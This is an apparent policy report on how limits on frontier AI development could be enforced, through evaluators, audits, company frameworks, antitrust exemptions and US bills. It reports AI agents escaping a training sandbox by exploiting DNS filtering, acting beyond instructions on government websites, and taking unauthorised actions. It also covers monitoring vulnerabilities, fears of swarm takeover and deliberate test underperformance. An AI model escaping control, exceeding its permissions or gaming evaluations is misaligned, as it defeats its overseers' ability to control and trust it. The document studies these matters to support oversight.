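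**What happens after a breach.** Under the terms published so far, evaluators can report a problem but cannot stop a training run. Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior safety employee responsible for responding to findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. If that failed, they would go to a government body. Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessment, with public reports at least quarterly.

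A quarterly report would be too slow as the only warning of a breach. At the rate since February 2026, OpenAI's log-perplexity falls by about 0.039 in three months, almost two thirds of the gap between 0.76 and 0.70. Within days, evaluators would need to notify someone with the power to act.

They would also need to return after the company says it has fixed a problem. METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents during a three-week exercise. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

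### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

Periodic audits work well for quantities that build up over time, such as a year's training compute, but poorly for short deadlines. METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May, and its reviews of the August report in October and November. On that schedule, an audit of Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days might not appear until the wait was over. A company can also prepare for an audit if it knows the date, which is why Charnock and colleagues include unannounced visits among the options.

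Incident reports are quicker but cover only events that somebody notices. A company could train a model far above a compute cap without causing any incident. Incident reports help enforcement mainly by showing that a model can do more than its tests suggested, or that monitoring is weaker than the company believed. A serious incident should therefore lead to an inspection even if the company's figures are all below the limit.

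Whistleblowers can reveal what is missing from the records, such as an undeclared project or a decision to ignore a warning. If 20 people know about a forbidden training run and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance that anyone reports it falls to about 10%. Protection from retaliation can therefore matter as much as the number of witnesses, which may shrink as AI agents take over more of the research.

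A whistleblower's account is weak evidence by itself, because the person may have seen only part of a project or have a grievance. The public had no way to check what anonymous employees told Axios about uncontrollable internal models. An inspector with access to job records and checkpoints could check such claims, so whistleblower channels would be most useful if they led directly to such an inspector. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to be able to speak candidly with staff one to one.

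### Who could hold a common test set

Comparing companies fairly would require a shared test that none of them has seen. METR used scores that Anthropic supplied for its AECI analysis, but a common limit would need an outside body to keep the test and run it the same way on every company's models.

For log-perplexity, the procedure could be fairly simple:

1. The keeper collects text written after the models' training data ends and shows it to no developer.
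2. An embedded evaluator at each company loads the text onto an isolated computer and uses a fingerprint to confirm that the checkpoint is the right one.
3. The evaluator runs the test with the same settings everywhere and reports only the score in bits per byte.
4. The evaluator deletes the text, and the keeper replaces it regularly, rescoring older checkpoints on each new text.

Running this test would take little computation and would be easier than agreeing on a keeper. Running a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly ten minutes on a server with eight of the chips described above. If errors on individual tokens are independent with a standard deviation of 1.5, the random error in the average would be about 0.0005.

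A government institute such as AISI is probably the best body to run the test, because it already tests frontier models and doesn't depend on AI companies for money. But it needs a legal right to test every model, or a company could punish it by withdrawing access. A non-profit such as METR or Epoch AI has relevant expertise but would have the same problem. A body run by the AI companies could organise the work more easily, but the companies would then control a test meant to check them.

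The text should be kept secret to prevent memorisation, and also because a company that knew the text could make its model predict it badly to appear to comply with a cap. To detect this, the keeper could compare the score with results on other fresh text of the same kind and investigate any large difference.

Capability tests are harder to keep secret. An agent may work on one task for hours, and the company's logs could record everything it sees. The keeper could run these tests on its own computers, but the company would then have to send out the model's weights or provide remote access to the model. Remote access protects the weights but makes it harder to confirm which model is answering. An embedded evaluator could confirm this on site.

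## Enforcement by the companies themselves

An outside body can show that a company has failed a shared test, but unless a law applies, the company decides what happens next. A voluntary limit therefore depends on the company's own rules and on what it would lose by breaking them.

### How a company binds itself

Enforcement usually starts with a published framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that states a threshold and the safeguards a model needs above it. Someone inside the company then has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and the company has to promise to stop if the safeguards aren't ready. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the first RSP contained such a promise and also committed Anthropic to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer.

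OpenAI has a more specific rule for stopping activity that its monitoring system flags. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers.

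The company can rewrite all these rules, which is their weakness, but pressure from outside the safety team can discourage it from doing so. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices lead others to copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

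The chief executive is describing his own company's influence, but embedded evaluators fit the pattern. OpenAI signed its agreements two months after Anthropic committed to the idea. Such pressure works best on practices that outsiders can see. A recruit can check whether a company has evaluators, but not whether it has secretly trained a model past its own limit.

### Promises kept, changed and dropped

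The record is mixed:

| Promise or plan | What the company did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would not release a risky model without sufficient safeguards | Released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections | Kept |
| Anthropic would pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place | Revised the policy in February 2026 | Changed |
| OpenAI would strengthen safeguards while developing a Critical model | Slowed work on Astra in August 2026 | Kept |
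| OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-level access | Signed agreements in November 2026 that Mowshowitz considers narrower | Partly kept |
| METR would check how Anthropic divides its compute | Ended the check midway in autumn 2026 | Dropped |

Claude Opus 4 was the first model to trigger Anthropic's third level of protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. However, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the company for weakening its policy.

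The larger change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of the RSP. Anthropic's main reason was that the risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If it stopped while less careful competitors continued, they would determine the pace of development, and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research on the most advanced models. *The Voluntary Brake* calls this a serious argument but uses it to argue that if stopping alone would put a cautious company at too great a disadvantage, its promise to stop can't be the public's final protection.

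OpenAI's delay of Astra is the clearest case of a framework changing what a company did. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Eleven days after announcing the delay, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework to cover training as well as deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This could make the rules stricter, but it also shows that the company can change its main safety document whenever it likes.

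The promises that the companies kept delayed them by weeks, while the one that Anthropic changed could have stopped its work indefinitely. This pattern is tentative because there are so few cases, but it is what one would expect from Anthropic's own argument.

### From the employees' letter to OpenAI's September pause

The July open letter on pacing had 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Employees have real power over their employers because experienced researchers are hard to replace. Yet the signatories addressed the US government, which suggests they didn't expect their employers to solve the problem alone.

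The companies' first pauses followed security failures. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also reassigned teams to security work and let each team return only after it had met certain criteria. About 150 product engineers moved, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). These criteria were minor internal checks, and Axios noted that neither company was stopping training altogether.

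In mid-September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits them, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

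Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to advance much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

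He also explained why he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about the risks of stronger systems. Today's models give safety researchers much more to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

OpenAI's second pause began days later. On 20 September, an agent in a closed training environment got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot by exploiting weak filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its latest models.

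OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future. OpenAI itself would judge when it had met the condition for resuming.

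Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. The public learned of this on 23 October, when OpenAI said it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If competitors had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did, they would have needed a faster way to find out that it had resumed.

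OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reports. OpenAI lost 11 days, which is about 8% of the roughly 4.6 months it would need, at its recent rate of progress, to reduce its log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70. It also abandoned the training run in which the agent escaped, and planned a new one with more alignment measures. But ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, so the pause did not directly interrupt sales.

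### The White House Accord and Anthropic's next steps

On 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that companies should set up:

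1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

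The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord covers much of the checking that a limit would need, but none of its four layers sets a maximum capability or a condition for stopping. It creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, so the main penalty for a breach is damage to a company's reputation.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei presents Anthropic's 14-day research wait and its other voluntary measures as first steps towards his principles for legislation. Anthropic hopes to formalise them over time.

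Lifland estimates that the wait and the pretraining delay gain a few weeks at most, much less than the year or two that Amodei thinks would be valuable. Amodei would expect this, since only his first step relies on one company acting alone.

### Why each company gains by breaking a shared limit

Suppose companies A and B agree on a limit, and each then secretly decides whether to comply. The payoffs below combine each company's profits with the harm it expects from unsafe AI. The units are arbitrary, and A's payoff comes first.

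| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A breaks the limit** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 8 by breaking it and 6 by keeping it. If B breaks the limit, A gets 4 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking the limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 4, although each would get 6 if both kept the limit. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

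A fine can deter cheating, but its effect depends on the chance of detection. A company that expects its competitor to comply gains 2 by cheating, so the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 2. The fine therefore has to be more than 8 if inspectors catch 25% of breaches, but only more than 2.5 if they catch 80%.

**Conditional promises.** A could instead promise to keep the limit only as long as B does. If A always notices a breach and can respond at once, B can no longer get 8 and must choose between 6 for complying and 4 for starting a race, so it complies. If A notices a breach with probability q, B expects 8 − 4q from cheating, and the promise deters B only if q exceeds one half.

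Anthropic has offered to slow or temporarily pause frontier development if other leading developers verifiably do the same, according to tokenfeed's *Claude is now helping build the next Claude*. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced companies, rules for starting and ending it, and someone to oversee it. Conditional promises have no effect, however, if every company waits for the others to slow down first.

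If companies decide each quarter whether to comply, they can also punish a competitor's breach by breaking the limit themselves from then on. For example, if the contest has a 10% chance of ending each quarter, a company that always complies can expect a total payoff of 60, while one that cheats and is discovered by its competitor a quarter later can expect 44. Complying remains the better choice as long as discovery takes no more than six quarters.

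If the contest has a 60% chance of ending each quarter, a company gets 10 from complying and about 10.7 from cheating. Recursive self-improvement could make cheating the better choice in this way, because a company that expected one breakthrough to settle the race would have little reason to fear retaliation. A shared limit is therefore easier to establish before companies believe the race is nearly over.

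The payoffs also depend on how dangerous a company thinks its own models are. If A expected accidents to lower its payoff by an extra 3.5 whenever it broke the limit, it would do better by complying even if B did not. This may help explain why OpenAI paused alone in September. One of its agents had just escaped, and a short pause set it back much less than giving up the race would have.

### Antitrust law

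An agreement that solved this problem could be illegal in the US. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without studying their effects. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges in the most serious cases.

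How much legal risk the companies face depends on what they agree:

| What the companies do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Each sets its own limit independently | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| They jointly ask Congress for a mandatory limit | Generally protected as petitioning the government |
| They share safety findings or develop a common test | Usually defensible if they don't exclude competitors or exchange commercial plans |
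| They agree not to train or sell models above a certain level | Risky, because they are jointly restricting their products |

The companies would argue that a race makes AI unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when a society of engineers said its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A limit on AI differs from a ban on price competition, and a court might accept that safeguards improve the product, but the companies would be taking a large legal risk.

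Regulators also have good reason to distrust competitors who agree to slow down. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies settled without admitting guilt. A joint limit on AI could likewise protect the leading companies from competition while they describe it as a safety measure.

Even a public conditional promise could create antitrust problems. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case accusing Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, of using an earnings call to offer its only major rival an end to their price war. An offer to slow down for safety is different, but companies should limit it to safety measures and leave out prices and customers.

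Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. US law already provides several kinds:

- **Business review letters.** The Justice Department can tell companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reduce the risk of prosecution but would not stop private lawsuits.
- **Research ventures.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects registered joint research and standards work from triple damages. This could help companies develop a common safety test, but it does not generally cover an agreement to restrict each member's own research.
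- **Approved voluntary agreements.** Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under an agreement that the government has approved for national defence. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

The Defense Production Act comes closest to what a joint limit would need, because the companies would coordinate under government supervision. However, the pandemic agreement was meant to increase supplies, and it is uncertain whether the law could cover an agreement to hold back a product. A new exemption passed by Congress would be safer. It could be restricted to limits that an agency had approved, require public reports, and expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

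### Who should set the pace

Some critics object to giving the companies this role at all. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubts that Anthropic's talk of a pause is sincere and thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies the internet and politics, accepts that Amodei believes what he says but argues that commercial ambitions will still come first. He says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. As evidence of these priorities, he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

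Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. The government requires banks to accept supervisors, whose findings can lead to large fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that power to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. He argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the company's staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there. If the industry's funders match those salaries, he argues, the evaluators will depend on the people they are meant to check.

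METR's experience partly supports this. Anthropic could redact METR's findings, ended one of METR's checks midway, and had offered a job to a member of METR's team. But METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and it published conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic, including that the company's public risk report understated how much its work had accelerated. Evaluators without government backing can therefore expose a problem but can't make the company fix it.

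The main reply to Karpf is that companies can act before governments pass laws. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training the same week Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes". Karpf would like the FTC to enforce existing rules more aggressively, but this also depends on a government that wants to act.

Voluntary rules can also make later laws easier to pass, even if the companies' original promises are not binding. *Responsible scaling policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post defending Anthropic's policy, argues that lawmakers can more easily require a safeguard that many companies already use or publicly support. Existing practice would then become the legal minimum.

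The reply justifies voluntary limits as a temporary measure, but doesn't show that companies should decide how strict the limits are. A minimum based on what companies already do may also be too low, because they are most likely to adopt the least burdensome safeguards. The Accord's signatories accepted that writing its measures into law might eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving them legal force. That would give audits the government backing Karpf demands, but the Accord would still contain no limit for the auditors to enforce.

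## Enforcement by governments

A company can make promises for itself, but it can't bind a competitor that refuses to join. Amodei's essay of 30 November concedes that one defecting company could endanger the public even if all the others operated safely, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports. A law applies to every company within a government's reach. How far it can hold a developer back depends on which of five tools it uses:

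| Tool | Effect on the developer | Laws that use it | Proposals that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Must publish safety plans and report incidents | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | SAFE AI Act |
| Audit | Must let outsiders examine its models or practices | EU AI Act, Illinois's SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
| Approval before release | Must wait for permission | None | MONITOR Act |
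| Power to order a halt | Must stop if officials say so | EU AI Act, US export controls | SAFE AI Act, AI Kill Switch Act |
| Ban | May not build the system at all | None | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

Officials can keep a model off the market either by requiring approval before release or by using a power to order a halt. If they do nothing, the developer cannot release the model under an approval rule but can go ahead under a halting power. A slow agency therefore hurts developers more under an approval rule and exposes the public to more risk under a halting power. A halting power can also cover training and internal use, which a rule requiring approval before release does not.

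### What existing laws require

None of the four main laws on frontier models caps capability. The EU AI Act comes closest, because it lets officials restrict individual models. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, if it considers this necessary.

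This power concerns models on the EU market, so it would do little about a model that an American company trained and used only inside its own offices. A voluntary code of practice under the Act, which most leading developers have signed, is broader. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

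California and New York rely on disclosure, and put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue:

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, secure the models | Publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework |
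| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in the EU and about $1 million in California. If such a company expected to gain $10 million by breaking a rule once, California's fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught.

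These laws don't let either state order a company to withdraw a model. The states could still hold one back indirectly, because a large developer must follow its published framework. If the framework promises to stop at some threshold, going past it is a violation. But the company writes the framework and may change it, and California requires only that it publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic revised its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this.

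New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version omits this ban. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor can find that a company has broken its own rules, which might never come to light through disclosure alone.

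California may soon adopt much stricter rules. On 7 December 2026, state senators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The moratorium would be a cap on one kind of system.

### The bills in Congress

Three federal bills would regulate frontier AI, and a fourth would ban part of it. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

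| Bill | What triggers its rules | Who sets the standard | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In the July version, a developer's size | No binding federal safety standards | The government may block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | The new regulator, relying on independent verifiers | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use or release of a frontier model | The Commerce Department | Blocked releases, emergency halts, civil penalties and liability |
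| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or listed "precursor" traits | Congress, in the law itself | A permanent ban |

**The FRONTIER Act** began as part of a much longer draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Duties varied with the size of the developer and included risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the July bill, notes that the bill allowed the government to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.

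The definitions in such bills determine which incidents developers must report. The earlier draft would have required reports of some incidents that had caused no actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California and New York generally require reports only when there is death, injury or property loss, but they also cover cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, which the federal draft omitted. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt, might therefore fall outside the state laws unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI.

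Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive of the three bills. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in early December, would require developers to get a licence for each advanced model before releasing it. Independent organisations would test the models, as under the FRONTIER Act.

**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

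It is also the only one of the three that addresses pacing directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The bounds could instead apply to development inputs, which might mean a cap on research compute like the one Lifland prefers. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

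The draft does not set a rate of growth. The companies would specify the bounds, so how strict the limits were would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject bounds that were too loose. CAISI would also have to choose a measure, and today's measures give different estimates of how fast capability is growing.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** in September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The ban would apply even to developers that showed good safeguards, which makes it a cap in the strictest sense.

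The list of "precursor" traits matters more in practice than the definition of superintelligence. Inspectors could look for a listed trait in a weaker model, but they could confirm superintelligence only after a superintelligent system existed. But a list broad enough to give early warning may also cover useful systems that are far from superintelligent. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

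A fifth bill would require developers to build in a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. The switch would help enforce any of the other bills, since an order to stop is useless if the company can't carry it out. It would not help with a copy that had escaped or been stolen.

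Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which improves the bills' chances. The policy scholar Steven Cohen told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so it would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, another policy scholar, thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

### Amodei's five principles for legislation

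Amodei presents his five principles as an early outline of a law. Stanton summarises them:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or begins to use one internally. It also discloses serious incidents, and shares sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
2. **Mandatory testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for risks from biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security.
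3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** The law prevents full recursive self-improvement, for example through a compulsory waiting period.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three principles mostly concern disclosure and auditing, but the second would also let the government block internal training and use, as well as commercial releases, if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. He argues that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

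The SAFE AI Act contains something close to all five of Amodei's principles. However, its evaluators would work for the government, and it adds liability, which is not one of the five.

His concern about secret decisions has an obvious precedent, because his own company had lost two models to such a decision five months earlier.

### How the US government took two models offline

The case began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. President Trump then considered an executive order to set up a voluntary reporting system for advanced AI releases. He delayed it, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

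A few weeks later, the White House issued a weaker version that invited companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. It also ruled out mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits for frontier models, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, unless it had a licence. The immediate cause was a reported jailbreak. The order covered foreign employees of American companies and security experts in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models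 off for everyone, including Americans.

The department used a power designed for a different purpose. With an "is informed" letter, it can tell a company that a particular export needs a licence without first making a public rule. Such letters usually concern specific buyers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction. Just Security, a legal journal, considers the power familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had strong reasons to comply, because wilfully breaching US export controls is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

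The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on both models on 30 June, and the models became available again the next day.

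The case is almost the reverse of Altman and Brockman's proposal, which has a principle for setting limits but nobody to enforce them. Commerce could enforce its order with a severe penalty, but it published no measure of capability, set no maximum and stated no condition for lifting the order. Lutnick's reference to safeguards makes the order look like a gate, but a competitor could not have learnt from the case what its own model would need to pass.

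### Whether this amounts to licensing

Licensing makes an activity illegal without permission. By that definition, the June order was a licensing rule for two models. It is less clear whether the United States now has a general licensing system for frontier AI, despite an executive order that rules one out.

R Street, which favours free markets, says the June directive amounts to the mandatory pre-clearance that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, agrees that the framework is voluntary in name only and sees an emerging system of "de facto licensing". The government can reply that no rule requires a company to submit a model, and that the order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks.

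Later events support the critics' view. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about how the voluntary framework works. OpenAI initially restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and a company that has seen officials take a competitor's models offline has good reason to treat a request as an order. Hashim and colleagues likewise describe the MONITOR Act as formalising what the administration already does.

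A formal licence would at least give developers written criteria and a decision they could appeal. It would also make refusals a normal part of the system. OpenAI itself advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, before political opinion turned against regulation.

The June order may also have lacked a sound legal basis. Customers of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. The Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department itself does not count potential access to answers that don't yet exist as a release of technology. A Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws on transferring technology to cover merely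 using it.

Lawfare calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It says the legal reach of these controls depends on what they cover, such as only the model's weights or also dangerous content the model might produce. A government that relied on export controls for a permanent limit would probably have to defend that choice in court. Export controls are also poorly suited to limiting training, because an American company can train a model without exporting anything.

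### Scarce expertise

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a blueprint for an approval rule and concludes that the rule would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

Assessing frontier models would not take many people by government standards. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks. If five companies each released four frontier models a year, similar work on all 20 would take about 550 staff-weeks, or 12 people working full time. Testing each model for every major risk would take much more work, but even ten times as much would require only about 120 people. Hiring them would be difficult because AI companies compete for the same experts and pay far more.

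The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on private verifiers, who can pay higher salaries than an agency. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that someone would have to build this industry from scratch. It thinks government testing could be faster and more independent, given that there are only about five frontier companies to assess. The SAFE AI Act would use government testing.

Liability could compensate for some of the missing expertise, because a court can judge the harm a model has done without having to predict it. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the other duties would have no consequences without liability for severe harm. The weakness of liability is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

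### Capture by large companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Large AI companies could benefit from strict rules if smaller competitors can't afford to comply with them. Large companies also know more about frontier models than any regulator, so officials depend on their advice.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), signatories including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute propose three remedies. They want binding standards set by the government instead of by companies, mandatory independent audits, and a continued right for states to add stricter rules. Keeping that right would help because a company that had captured one regulator would still face others.

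Duties that depend on a developer's size reduce the burden on small firms. Under a revenue threshold, however, a small company may distil a dangerous model from a larger one and owe fewer duties than the company that trained the original.

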